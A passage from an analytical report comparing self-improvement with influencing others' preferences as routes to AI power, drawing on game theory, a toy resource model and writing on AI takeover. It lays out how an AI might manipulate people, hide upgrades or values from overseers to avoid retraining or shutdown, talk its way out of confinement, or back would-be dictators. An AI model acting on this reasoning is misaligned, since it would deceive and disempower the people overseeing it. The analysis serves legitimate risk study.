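| Reciprocal with reciprocal | 41.6 | 41.6 |

The reciprocal agents were trained with Advantage Alignment, while the cooperative ones were trained to maximize the two players' combined total. Piche and colleagues then trained new agents to do as well as possible against a fixed opponent. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with little reasoning, the new agent learned to take advantage, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. Against a reciprocal agent, it learned to cooperate. Like the outsider's promise, the reciprocal agent's behavior made cooperation worthwhile, and the new agent learned this by playing.

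The method is not yet dependable, since two of the eight training runs ended in greedy behavior. It also requires access to the other agent's advantages during training, but not afterward.

Others can shape an agent only if it adapts to them. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, half the time against each other and half the time against randomly chosen fixed strategies. The agents weren't told which kind of opponent they faced, so they had to work it out during the game and adjust. When the researchers froze one of these agents and trained another against it, the second learned to extort the first. When two extorters then trained against each other, they pushed each other into cooperating. Agents that were told whom they were playing, or that trained without the fixed strategies,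 settled on defection.

The ability to adapt makes an agent more capable, but here it exposed the agent to extortion by an opponent that could exploit that ability. The results also suggest that the fairness of shaping depends on whether both sides can do it.

None of these methods alters the rewards the other agent receives. They alter its internal state, which is its parameters in LOLA and its beliefs in the newer method. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a single formula for both cases, separating the direct effect of a change in the agent's strategy from its effect through the opponent's internal state. But fixed rewards don't guarantee fixed goals. If Salib is right that trained systems often come to want things that merely accompanied reward, an agent that earns its rewards by cooperating might come to value cooperation itself. Shaping would then have changed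 that agent's preferences, perhaps without the shaper intending it.

### Changing oneself to win trust

If others don't believe an agent's promises, the agent could change itself so that it will keep them. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, by James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström, begins with a story about an AI that wants only paperclips and learns that its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after their interests, but they would realize that it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. It expects to make more paperclips this way than if they switched it off.

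The chess robot could do something similar on a smaller scale. Suppose its owner offers it a month of power, enough for 100 wins, if it does his accounts afterwards, which would take time it could use to win 10 games. Once the month is over, the robot gains nothing by doing the accounts. The owner foresees this and unplugs it at once, leaving it with no wins. But suppose the robot visibly changes its utility function so that breaking a promise counts as a loss of 20 wins. It will then prefer keeping its word, worth 100 − 10 = 90, to breaking it, worth 100 − 20 = 80. The owner therefore leaves it on, and even by its old standard it has 90 wins instead of none.

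Threats and bargaining work in much the same way. Omohundro had already suggested that an agent might deter attackers by giving itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge harms the agent itself. An agent splitting $100 with another could make itself hate any share below $80, and the other would probably settle for $20. If both agents did this, they would get nothing. An agent could also make itself so averse to giving in to blackmail that nobody would bother to try it.

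This seems to contradict goal preservation, but both follow from the same rule. The agent judges a change from *U* to *U*′ by its present utility function, and makes the change only if

E[*U* | it adopts *U*′ and others respond] > E[*U* | it keeps *U* and others respond]

The left side is usually smaller, but it can be larger if others treat the agent better for having *U*′. Miller and colleagues therefore expect an agent to change its utility function mainly when it cares how others will treat it and they can at least partly observe that function. An AI far more powerful than everyone else would have little reason to make such a change. Goal preservation is only an instrumental goal, so an agent can rationally give up some of it if it gains enough in return.

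The danger is that the changed agent may then accept further changes that the original agent would have refused. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and each adopts a utility function that gives half its weight to each product. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. War would leave the universe with 150 of each product, while giving in would leave 400 thumbtacks and no paperclips. Their shared utility function values war at 150 and giving in at 200, so they give in. The former paperclip maximizer has agreed to two changes, each sensible at the time, and now wants to get rid of paperclips.

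Miller and colleagues suggest that the agent should have included in its first change a rule against any later change that would be worse by its original goal. But its ally would then have trusted it less, because the next change could have erased the agent's fondness for thumbtacks. The agent has to choose how much to restrict its future changes, and the more securely it protects its original goal, the less it can offer in exchange for help.

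An agent would do better still if it could convince others that it had changed its goals when it hadn't, or hide a mechanism that later restored its old ones. Others would know this and demand evidence that is hard to fake. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI might show its code, or submit the code to a program that reveals only the AI's utility function. That could work for an agent with an explicit utility function, but it would be much harder for the trained systems Salib describes, which can't read their own goals.

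Honesty can also do an agent more harm than good. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker stays away if it knows the castle is strong, destroys the castle if it knows it is weak, and raids the fields if it is unsure. An AI that can't lie will announce that the castle is strong when it is, so the attacker can infer from silence that the castle is weak. With losses of 100 for destruction and 20 for a raid, this AI loses 50 on average, while one that everyone knows might lie loses 20.

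The most extreme prediction concerns many AIs that compete for scarce resources, have the same technology, don't coordinate, and die if they fall slightly behind. If giving more weight to being a good ally or a dangerous enemy brings in more resources, each AI must give it almost all the weight in its utility function, and little of its original goal remains. AIs that had some slack or agreed on a limit could keep more of their goals. Even so, the extreme case shows that an agent can lose its original goal by changing itself to win others' help.

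An agent need not change its final goal to make a promise credible if it has another way to bind itself. The robot could give its prize money to a neighbour, who would pay it to the owner if the accounts weren't done. This would make the robot's promise credible, just as throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken makes a driver's commitment not to swerve credible.

### When a bargain is enough

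When an agent can reliably bargain for someone's help, changing that person's preferences saves it only what it would have paid them. Suppose a night of chess is worth 15 to the robot, and the electricity to leave it on costs the owner 10 in the same units. Without a bargain, getting the owner to enjoy chess would gain the robot the full 15. If the robot can instead pay him slightly more than 10, it already gains nearly 5, and changing his preferences would add only the 10 or so that it pays him. If the electricity cost him only 1, the robot would save about 1, which might not be worth the effort of changing his mind or the risk that he would find out.

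Changing people's preferences saves the robot nothing when the outcome it wants is already an equilibrium. Suppose two players would each enjoy a chess tournament if the other came, but would rather stay at home than turn up alone. If the robot makes a believable promise to compensate either player for turning up alone, both come and the robot pays nothing, so it would gain nothing from making either of them keener on chess.

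A robot that cannot make credible promises can still win its owner's help through reciprocity, if the two deal with each other often enough for the owner to learn that cooperation benefits him. Reciprocity doesn't help against an owner who is about to scrap the robot, because the robot will have no later chance to reward or punish him.

Bargains also fail when the robot can't check what it is paying for. The owner might take the money and secretly slow the processor down at night to save electricity. If the robot couldn't tell this from an ordinary fault, it couldn't make the payment depend on the owner leaving the processor alone. An owner who wanted the robot to win would do so even if no one were watching.

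Influencing others' preferences has its clearest advantage when an agent needs lasting support. At 10 a night, a year of power costs 3,650, and the robot has to keep paying even if it breaks down and can't earn anything, which is when it most needs help. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) offers some evidence from simulation. Agents that learned to predict their partners better cooperated only slightly more. Agents that gave enough weight to their partner's welfare cooperated almost all the time, whether or not they kept learning about the partner.

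Even then, if the changed preference is weak, it gives the robot little protection. An owner who values the night's games at 12 and pays 10 for electricity gains only 2 by leaving the robot on, so a neighbour who wants quiet could pay him 3 to unplug it.

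## Comparing the two routes in one model

So far, whether the chess robot gained more from a better algorithm or a friendlier owner has depended on details such as how likely the owner was to unplug it. A more general comparison can start from how much of the world an agent already controls. The model below is an illustration invented for this report, and its numbers are not estimates.

Suppose an agent holds a share *r* of all resources, including money, labour and computers, and uses them with efficiency *e*. Everyone else together holds the remaining 1 − *r* and uses it with efficiency *f*. A fraction *L* of their resources serves the agent's goal because the owners have come to want the same thing. The value the agent gets is then

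*V* = *e* · *r* + *f* · *L* · (1 − *r*)

Self-improvement raises *e*, and preference influence raises *L*. At the start, *e* and *f* are both 1 and *L* is 0, so an agent with 1% of all resources gets a value of 0.01.

### What 5% of everyone else is worth

If that agent wins 5% of the others' resources over to its goals, *V* rises to 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0595. To do as well by self-improvement, it would have to raise *e* to 5.95, getting almost six times as much out of its own resources. For an agent that starts with half of all resources, winning over the same share of the others' resources raises *V* only from 0.5 to 0.525, which it could match by becoming 5% more efficient.

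| Agent's share of resources | *V* at the start | *V* after winning over 5% of the rest | *e* that would match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.0595 | 5.95 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.145 | 1.45 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.525 | 1.05 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.905 | 1.006 |

Self-improvement multiplies the value of the agent's own resources, while influence adds a fraction of everyone else's. When *f* is 1, self-improvement matches a given *L* if it raises the agent's efficiency to 1 + *L*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which falls quickly as *r* grows. An agent that could either double its efficiency or win over 5% of the others' resources should choose influence if it holds less than about 4.8% of all resources, and self-improvement if it holds more.

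This comparison favors small agents because it assumes that they can win over 5% of others' resources as easily as large ones can. That 5% is almost five times what the agent with 1% owns, but only a twentieth of what the agent with half owns. Suppose instead that an agent can win over only a fraction of others' resources equal to its own share. The small agent then wins over 1% of the rest, which it could match with an *e* of 1.99, while the large one wins over half of the rest, which it could match with an *e* of 1.5. Under this assumption, most of the difference between the two agents disappears.

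Which assumption is more realistic depends on how the influence works. A good argument may convince as many people whether a poor person or a rich one makes it, but an advertising campaign reaches only as many people as its sponsor can pay for. The model also leaves out the resources that either route requires. If the agent could buy the same help, changing others' preferences would save it only the price of that help.

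### When the attempt can fail

Now suppose the attempt to influence others fails with probability *q*, and that failure costs the agent everything, perhaps because people discover what it is doing and shut it down. The attempt is better than doing nothing if

(1 − *q*) · [*r* + *L*(1 − *r*)] > *r*

With *L* at 5%, an agent with 1% of all resources should go ahead if *q* is below about 83%, while an agent with half of all resources should go ahead only if *q* is below about 4.8%.

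The agents may also have the option of improving themselves. If the small agent could double its efficiency without risk, it would get 0.02, and attempting to influence others' preferences would be worthwhile only if *q* were below about 66%. The large agent would get 1 by doubling its efficiency but only 0.525 from a successful attempt at influence, so it shouldn't make the attempt even if success were certain.

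Losing everything is also a harsh penalty. If the agent lost only half of its resources on failure, the small agent could accept a failure chance of up to about 91% and the large one up to about 9%.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) instead models an AI that may confront humans before they can shut it down, and assumes that confrontation always succeeds but has a one-off cost *C* for the resources spent and any damage done. We can borrow this assumption for influence, although confronting people is different from changing what they want. If influence always worked and had a cost of *C*, the small agent would try it whenever *C* was below 0.0495, and the large agent whenever *C* was below 0.025. These limits differ by a factor of two, while the earlier limits of 83% and 4.8% differ by a factor of seventeen, so the large agent's caution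 comes mostly from having more to lose.

Self-improvement can also go wrong, for instance by changing the agent's goals. As with the chess robot's upgrade, how much risk is worth taking depends on the size of the gain relative to what the agent already has. To double *e*, any agent without supporters should accept up to a 50% chance of losing everything, whatever its share *r*.

### Gains that build on each other

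The first table compares a single gain in efficiency with a single gain in support. Self-improvement looks better if each improvement makes the next one easier. Suppose each round of self-improvement raises the agent's efficiency by 20%, while each round of influence wins over 5% of the resources that don't yet serve its goal. After ten rounds, an agent that started with 1% of the resources would have a *V* of about 0.06 from self-improvement alone or 0.41 from influence alone. Self-improvement would overtake influence in round 24. An agent that started with half of the resources would do better with self-improvement from the first round.

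Improvements may also get harder to find. If the first round adds 20% and each later gain is a tenth smaller than the one before, *e* levels off at about 6.7. Even with unlimited rounds, the small agent would then gain no more than it would by winning over about 6% of the others' resources.

Economists have begun to study which of these patterns AI research will follow. One difficulty is that people define "recursive self-improvement" very differently, according to a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that the answer depends on two feedback loops. Progress in one area of research speeds up research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome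 diminishing returns to new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to a singularity, or runaway growth, within six years.

These results concern research across an economy. In the second loop, a lone agent with 1% of all resources can put only its own output back into research. Even if self-improvement would eventually serve its goals better, the agent may need other people's money and computers to reach that point.

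### A limit on support, but not on efficiency

*L* can't rise above 1. When everyone's resources serve the agent's goal and *e* and *f* are still 1, *V* is 1, whatever share the agent started with. Influence can therefore multiply the small agent's results by at most 100, and those of an agent that starts with half the resources by at most 2. The formula doesn't limit *e* in this way, although the laws of physics presumably would.

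Once an agent has supporters, it can also gain by making them more efficient. Suppose the small agent has gained the support of 5% of the rest. Doubling its own efficiency would add 0.01 to *V*, while doubling its supporters' efficiency would add 0.0495. An agent that finds a better way of working should therefore share it with them, as long as they keep its goal and opponents can't copy the method.

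### When one route changes the other

So far, *e* and *L* have been independent, but a more capable agent may also be more persuasive. Suppose that each time the small agent doubles its efficiency, it can also win over another 5% of the others' resources without using extra resources of its own. The first doubling then adds 0.0595 to *V*, but only 0.01 of that comes from using its own resources better, so self-improvement helps this agent mainly by increasing its influence. For an agent with half of all resources, the same doubling adds 0.525, of which 0.5 comes from using its own resources better.

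An agent can also lose support by becoming more capable if the change frightens people. If the small agent starts with 5% support and doubling its efficiency reduces this to 3%, its *V* falls from 0.0595 to 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.99 = 0.0497. It would have done better not to upgrade, or to keep the upgrade secret.

Support may also fade. Suppose the small agent wins over 5% of the others' resources and then loses a tenth of its remaining support each month, while an upgrade would keep working. The support is then worth as much as an *e* of about 4.2 over ten months and only about 2 over fifty, compared with 5.95 if it didn't fade. The agent could keep renewing its influence, but each attempt would use resources and give people another chance to catch it. Support could also grow if the influence spreads, as when people who come to love chess teach their friends to play.

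### Rivals who fight back

The basic model treats people who don't support the agent as harmless, but some of them may work against it. Suppose each unit of resources used against the agent cancels one unit of the agent's resources. If the agent holds 1% of all resources, others can cancel everything it does with about 1% of theirs. If it holds half, they would need to use everything they have.

Economists have a more developed model of such conflicts. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, review models in which each side divides its resources between producing goods and appropriation, which means seizing other people's goods or defending its own. They call what each side spends on the contest its "guns", *G*. In a common version, the first side's chance of winning is

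*p*<sub>1</sub> = *G*<sub>1</sub><sup>*m*</sup> / (*G*<sub>1</sub><sup>*m*</sup> + *G*<sub>2</sub><sup>*m*</sup>)

The number *m* sets how strongly the outcome depends on who has more guns. The winner takes everything both sides produced. A side that builds more guns is more likely to win, but it produces less, which leaves less for the winner.

Suppose *m* is 1 and two equally productive sides have 60 and 40 units of resources. In equilibrium, both spend 25 on guns. They produce 35 and 15 units of goods, 50 in total. Each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 25, and the richer side gains nothing from its extra resources. The poorer side spends 62.5% of its resources on guns, and the richer side about 42%.

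In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) explains that poorer contenders have good reason to fight harder, so they often improve their position relative to richer ones. This resembles the result in the first table, where the agent with little of its own had the most to gain from what others held. But seizing someone's goods doesn't change what that person wants, so Hirshleifer's argument doesn't confirm that result.

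We can use the same equations to compare the two routes when there is a rival. Suppose the side with 60 units doubles its productivity. Total output rises to 80, but that side now gives up twice as many goods for each unit it puts into guns, so it gets fewer guns than its rival and its chance of winning falls to about 41%. It can expect about 33 units instead of 25, while the rival can expect about 47, so the upgrade helps the rival more. If the richer side instead got its rival to share its goal, neither would need guns, and all 100 units of goods would serve that goal.

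A smaller change in the rival's preferences might be enough. In this model, a rival that refused to buy any guns would lose everything to an opponent that had only a few, so the richer side could benefit almost as much from turning its rival into a pacifist.

The result depends on the kind of upgrade and the kind of conflict. A side that improved its weapons instead of its production would fight at an advantage. Hirshleifer finds that the richer side gains relative to the poorer one if conflict is decisive enough, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas warn that unequal sides may not end up equal when production is more complicated. They also knew of no attempt to estimate from data how guns translate into victories. Still, the example shows that an agent can become much more productive and keep little of the benefit.

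### Delegation games

Like the resource model, *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) considers both how capable an agent is and how far others share its goals. It studies people, called principals, who each hand a task over to a machine, called an agent. The machines then have to deal with one another.

Two self-driving cars illustrate the idea. Each can take the autobahn, which is worth 6 to the car, or the beachfront road, which is worth 2. If both take the same road, congestion costs each of them 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. The cars' payoffs are therefore:

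| | Second car takes autobahn | Second car takes beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| First car takes autobahn | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| First car takes beachfront | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

A car might take the autobahn although its passenger prefers the view, or take the wrong road because it can't work out which is better. These are control problems between a principal and an agent. The agents can also fail to cooperate. Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each, although they would average 4 if they took different roads.

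To measure control, Sourbut and colleagues define *individual alignment* as how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's. They first rescale the principal's utility function *û* and the agent's utility function *u*, so that two functions expressing the same preferences become identical. Then they measure the distance *m* between them:

Individual alignment = 1 − ½ · *m*(*û* − *u*)

The result is 1 if the two have identical preferences and 0 if they have opposite ones. It is about 0.29 for uncorrelated preferences under the distance measure Sourbut and colleagues use in their experiments.

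*Individual capability* is how well an agent responds to what the others do, whatever its goals are. If the others' choices leave it able to get anything from 2 to 10 and it gets 8, its capability in that game is 0.75, because 8 is three quarters of the way from the worst result to the best. Sourbut and colleagues considered measuring capability by the number of strategies open to an agent, but rejected this partly because an agent can sometimes gain by restricting its own options.

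They prove that alignment and capability can occur in any combination, much as the resource model at first lets *e* and *L* vary independently. But their capability measure is narrower than *e*. Both cars choose the best available road, so each has a capability of 1 and can't gain by choosing better. If the first car could get the second to prefer the beachfront, its own payoff would rise from 3 to 6. A faster engine might also help the first car, but it wouldn't count as greater capability under this measure, because it would change the game rather than how well the car plays it.

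Sourbut and colleagues also prove that controlling every agent perfectly can still lead to a very bad result. Their proof uses a prisoner's dilemma in which payoffs range from 0 to 1. The players average 1 − *x*/2 if both cooperate and *x*/2 if both defect, where *x* can be as small as we like. If each agent has exactly its principal's preferences and always makes its best choice, both defect. With *x* at 0.02, the principals average 0.01 instead of the 0.99 they would get if both agents cooperated.

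Making the agents' preferences similar doesn't always solve this. Sourbut and colleagues describe another family of games with a single equilibrium, in which the agents' preferences become almost identical as the number of available actions grows, yet the loss approaches the whole range of possible payoffs. In the resource model, winning someone over immediately puts their resources to work for the agent's goal, but these games suggest that people who want nearly the same thing may still fail to help each other if each acts alone.

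In experiments with random games, Sourbut and colleagues varied one measure at a time and held the others at 0.9. The principals did better as alignment or capability rose, whether between principal and agent or among the agents. In games with about ten outcomes, alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attributed to coordination being easy in small games.

This doesn't mean that influence generally serves an agent better than self-improvement. Sourbut and colleagues measure the average welfare of all the principals, while the resource model measures how well one agent does. When the first car gets the second to take the beachfront, the average payoff by the cars' original preferences rises from 3 to 4, but the second car's falls from 3 to 2. A change can therefore raise the average and greatly benefit the agent that causes it while harming the agent it changes.

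*ALIGN* (2026) studies a case closer to that of one agent looking for help, in which a principal asks several language models to propose answers to a problem. The paper proves that using several comparable models can be at least as good for the principal as using one, provided that their goals are not opposed to the principal's. Otherwise, the models may submit answers that undermine what the principal wants.

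### Agents with unrelated goals

The resource model starts with *L* at 0, which assumes that people who don't share an agent's goal ignore it. Whether this assumption is fair depends on how agents with unrelated goals affect each other.

Alex Turner and colleagues developed a measure called POWER for single agents. It is roughly the reward an agent can expect from a given position, averaged over many goals it might have. As with Tarsney's measure of power, positions that leave more options tend to score higher, and in an example from Thorstad, shutting down scores lowest. Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents that care almost as much about the distant future as about the present would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but their results covered only one agent at a time.

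Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, tested a version with two agents. One stands for a human and the other for a powerful AI that learns much faster. They first drew many random reward functions for the human and trained it to do as well as possible on each. Then they froze the human's strategies and trained the AI, with random reward functions of its own, to do as well as possible against them. For each agent and each state *s*, they calculated

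POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the agent's immediate reward, *V*(*s*) is the total reward it can expect from that state onwards, and E is the average over the random reward functions. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and is higher for agents that care more about the future. (This *V* is not the one in the resource model.)

The agents moved around a maze with 31 open cells. Their reward functions were statistically unrelated, so knowing what one wanted revealed nothing about what the other wanted. Harris and Suo then checked whether states that gave one agent more POWER also tended to give more to the other. The correlations were:

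| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four are negative. Although the agents' final goals were unrelated, positions that were good for one tended to be bad for the other. For instance, when short-sighted agents could share a cell, the human's POWER in one position was 0.680 when the AI stood in a corridor, but 0.653 when the AI stood at a junction, where it had more choices.

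Forbidding the agents to share a cell made the correlation less negative for short-sighted agents and more negative for far-sighted ones. Short-sighted agents both lost POWER when they stood next to each other, because each blocked the other's way, so they had a common interest in keeping apart. Far-sighted agents had more cause for conflict, because the AI's POWER was highest when it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor, where the human's POWER was especially low. Signs of this strategy appeared fairly suddenly as γ rose above about 0.9, which surprised Harris and Suo.

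Agents with unrelated goals compete even when neither can block the other, because the experiment assigns rewards to states, and a state includes both agents' positions. Each agent therefore cares where the other one is. When the AI moves towards a state it likes, it may take the human out of a state the human likes. Agents that cared only about their own positions would have no such conflict if they could share a cell. The experiment also gives the AI a large advantage, because the human's strategies stay as they were before the AI learned anything. Two agents that kept adapting to each other might compete less or learn to cooperate.

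Even with these limits, the results suggest that *L* = 0 may be too optimistic a starting point. If others' goals are unrelated to the agent's but concern the same parts of the world, the agent may leave them with less of what they want as it gains options. They then have a reason to oppose its self-improvement even if they have nothing against its goal.

The results also suggest that influence can be useful even when it falls well short of winning complete support. On a three-by-three grid, the same procedure gave a correlation of about −0.5 between the agents' POWERs when their goals were unrelated. A correlation of about 0.2 between their goals raised this to zero. When their goals were identical, the human gained POWER if the AI had more options. The figure of 0.2 depends on how the experimenters mixed shared and unrelated goals, so we can infer little about real agents from it. But if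 something similar holds elsewhere, an agent could make others much less hostile by changing their preferences only slightly.

An agent that wins over one agent may still turn another against it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) introduces a set of grids, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that learns to help the user. The researchers measure the bystander's ability to affect its surroundings only after training, so the assistant has no incentive to protect that ability. For example, the assistant could move a box out of the user's way and into the bystander's path. The bystander would then have a reason to resist the assistant, even if the user was happy with it.

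## Which route a very capable agent would take

In the resource model, the agents with the smallest shares gained the most from influencing others' preferences. A new AI system owns little or nothing, which suggests that it should start by influencing people. But in the best-known account of how an AI might become powerful, it improves itself first.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six skills that would help an AI take control of the world, and calls them "superpowers". *Superintelligence 8*, a post for a reading group that discussed the book on LessWrong, sums up what each would be good for:

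| Superpower | What an AI could do with it |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Make itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Reach distant goals and overcome opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escape human control, win support and get people to do what it wants |
| Hacking | Steal hardware, money and infrastructure, or escape human control |
| Technology research | Create weapons, surveillance and space transport |
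| Economic productivity | Earn money to spend on taking over |

An AI has a superpower in a skill only if it is far better at that skill than the rest of civilization combined. Social manipulation includes more than influencing preferences. For example, it also includes lying to get past a guard.

In Bostrom's main scenario, researchers build a "seed AI" that eventually becomes better than they are at designing AI. It then improves itself very quickly and picks up any superpowers it lacks. Only afterwards does it start working on people, by pretending to be friendly and, if they have confined it, talking its way out. The case for this order runs roughly as follows:

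1. An AI that is good enough at raising its own intelligence can use that skill to acquire the others.
2. No other skill gives it the rest so easily.
3. An AI that wants power should therefore improve itself first and turn to people later.

The claim that intelligence amplification would bring the other skills with it is hard to deny, mostly because of how Bostrom defines a superpower. An AI that beat all of humanity at AI research could presumably give itself better social skills. But we can infer little from the definition about an AI that is only somewhat better than the best researchers, or about whether AI systems will excel at research before they excel at persuasion. One commenter on *slightly super persuasion will do*, another LessWrong post, expected superhuman mathematics and programming to come long before superhuman persuasion, because evolution has optimized humans much more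 heavily for persuading each other than for those skills. The commenter also had doubts about this, since language models already seemed fairly persuasive. *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026) reports a study in which AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

A member of the reading group disputed that self-improvement has to come first. This reader argued that an AI could get human AI researchers to help it through very strong social manipulation, or through ordinary social skills and a lot of money, which it might earn or steal. Bostrom similarly writes that an AI with great strategic skill might get its programmers to concentrate on making it more intelligent. That might take little persuasion, because people who build AI already want more capable systems. The AI would only have to get them to choose it as the system to work on, which wouldn't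 require changing anyone's preferences.

Another reader in the group gave a reason to put off learning social skills. An AI that redesigns itself may lose what it has learned, so until its design is settled it should learn only what it needs to improve itself. The reader also warned that a competing project might overtake the AI while it was catching up on everything else. An AI that won supporters early would keep them after a redesign, provided they liked the new version too.

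The group also disagreed about how powerful social manipulation could become. One member imagined an AI that could study a person's internet activity and work out how to persuade them to do what it wanted, though some people may not be persuadable on some requests. Another thought the Soviet Union's efforts at social manipulation had achieved "pretty much nothing", but a third disagreed. Either way, a state's propaganda is weak evidence about what such an AI could achieve, because the AI could tailor every conversation to its listener.

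### Spreading values a little

Katja Grace, who writes about AI risk, argues that an AI with unusual values needn't wait until it can seize control of everything. In *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, a post on her blog world spirit sock stack, she imagines an AI that wants things to have red vertical stripes on them, near the letter X. It could design a flag with an X and stripes and say that the flag stands for something popular. It could introduce a new emoji, or a slang word for things that happen near red stripes. If its job was to talk to billions of people every day, it could simply take for granted that stripes are good. Her argument is:

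1. An AI that can't take over the world can still change what people want a little, and is far more likely to succeed at this than at taking over.
2. Taking over 1% of the world might bring about 1% of the future in expectation, so a small success isn't worth disproportionately less than a complete one.
3. An AI more powerful than one person, but not powerful enough to take over, should therefore usually spread its values instead of lying in wait.

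Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how the two claims work together. Suppose an AI that hides its values has a 1 in 1,000 chance of eventually controlling everything, so it can expect 0.1% of the future. If it reveals its values, it has a 50% chance of persuading 1% of the world to share them, which is worth 0.5% of the future. Revealing them is five times better, even if doing so rules out a takeover. But if the AI became capable enough to have more than a 0.5% chance of taking over, hiding them would be better.

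Grace compares influence with secretly waiting for power, which is not quite the same as self-improvement. An AI could spread its values and become more capable at the same time, unless being open about its values kept it from improving. That might happen, because developers who noticed an AI's enthusiasm for stripes could retrain it, a risk that a blogger with odd tastes doesn't face.

Grace thinks people would notice AI systems spreading their values much more easily than ones hiding their values and waiting to act. If she is right, we should expect less scheming, and powerful attempts to change human values long before any AI can take over. At worst, she writes, people could effectively lose everything of value by then, but she doesn't think this is certain. For example, if people enjoy communicating, and an AI gradually changes their symbols to satisfy some obscure urge of its own, both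 sides may be better off.

This visibility has limits. An AI that wrote essays praising stripes would be easy to spot, but one that took the value of stripes for granted in a billion conversations might not be, because no single user would see anything odd. Someone would have to compare many conversations to find the pattern.

#### From fashions to final goals

Grace says small changes are easy, "at least if superficial values changes will suffice". By superficial changes she means changes in what people want instrumentally or because of their circumstances. People like opera and delicate etiquette in one period and rock'n'roll in another, but their deeper values may have stayed the same.

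A change of this kind would satisfy an AI that just wants more stripes this year, but it is less useful to one that wants 1% of the future. Someone who wears stripes because they are fashionable will stop when the fashion changes, as the man who wore a suit to fit in stopped when his colleagues did. To get a lasting share of the future, the AI needs people to keep wanting stripes after they have thought about it and after it has stopped encouraging them. That may require changing their final preferences, and Grace gives no reason to think this is easy. Her claim about how likely influence is to succeed therefore concerns changes like following a fashion, but the value she assigns to influence may depend on changing final preferences.

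Superficial changes can sometimes last. If people wrote stripes into a law or a technical standard, the stripes might outlast the fashion because they would be hard to remove. An AI with superficial influence could try to use it to make changes that are hard to undo.

#### Is 1% of the world worth 1% of the future?

Grace herself raises a possible objection to proportional returns. In a long conflict between many sets of values, a small share may eventually shrink to nothing. She answers that if someone is going to end up with everything, there is some chance it will be the AI, and she isn't sure whether that chance is above or below 1%.

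The Moran process, a standard model from population genetics, can make this more precise. Suppose 10 people in a town of 1,000 share the AI's values. At each step, one person drops their values and copies somebody else's, until everyone agrees. If people copy all values equally often, the AI's values have exactly a 1% chance of ending up with everyone, so returns are proportional. But if people copy them *w* times as often as other values, the chance is

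(1 − *w*<sup>−10</sup>) / (1 − *w*<sup>−1000</sup>)

This is about 9.5% when *w* is 1.01 and about 1 in 220,000 when *w* is 0.99. A 1% difference in how readily people copy the values matters so much because it compounds at every step. So an AI with catchy values can expect far more than its initial share, while an AI with unappealing values can expect almost nothing unless it keeps promoting them.

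Returns also depend on what the AI wants. An AI that wants as many striped objects as possible gets about half as much from half the world. One that wants no unstriped objects anywhere gets nothing until it controls everything, so it would have more reason to gamble on a takeover. When Grace posted the piece to the Effective Altruism Forum as *partial value takeover without world takeover*, a reader commented that red stripes are fairly harmless, but an AI might want all humans to spend all their time making them. The reader suggested that the danger to people depends a lot on how "grabby" the values are, and so how compatible they are with a liberal, pluralistic world. People would presumably also resist grabby values harder, which makes Grace's small successes less likely for the agents that have the most to gain from them.

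#### Working through human allies

*Slightly super persuasion will do* describes a more aggressive form of influence, in which an AI could choose one or more ambitious people and help them take over a country. Its anonymous opponent in a debate had replied that power is like an efficient market, and that societies, unlike hacked computers, notice strange events, adapt and push back. The post answers that dictators have taken over countries anyway. Lenin, for example, failed for years until war gave him an opportunity, and the post argues that an AI could wait for opportunities too.

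According to the post, most people with such ambitions fail, so the AI could support several and concentrate on those who make progress. If ten candidates each have an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. But if each also has an independent 10% chance of exposing the AI, the chance that it is discovered is also about 65%. The plan also relies more on bargaining than on changing preferences, since would-be dictators already want power and the AI only has to help them get it.

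### When an agent no longer needs anyone

The post expects an AI that had gained power through humans to discard them eventually. If so, neither persuasion nor bargaining would matter to it for very long. The argument for this applies to more powerful agents than Grace's does:

1. An agent whose final goal doesn't concern other people cares what they want only because they can help or hinder it.
2. A sufficiently capable agent can get more by taking what they have than by winning them over.
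3. Such an agent has no reason to influence their preferences.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, give a mathematical model that supports the step about taking. They divide the universe into regions. In each region *i*, the agent chooses actions that may change the region's state *s*<sub>*i*</sub>, use up resources or produce new ones. It can use resources from one region in any other. Its utility is the sum of what it gets from the final state of each region:

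*U* = Σ *U*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*<sub>*i*</sub>)

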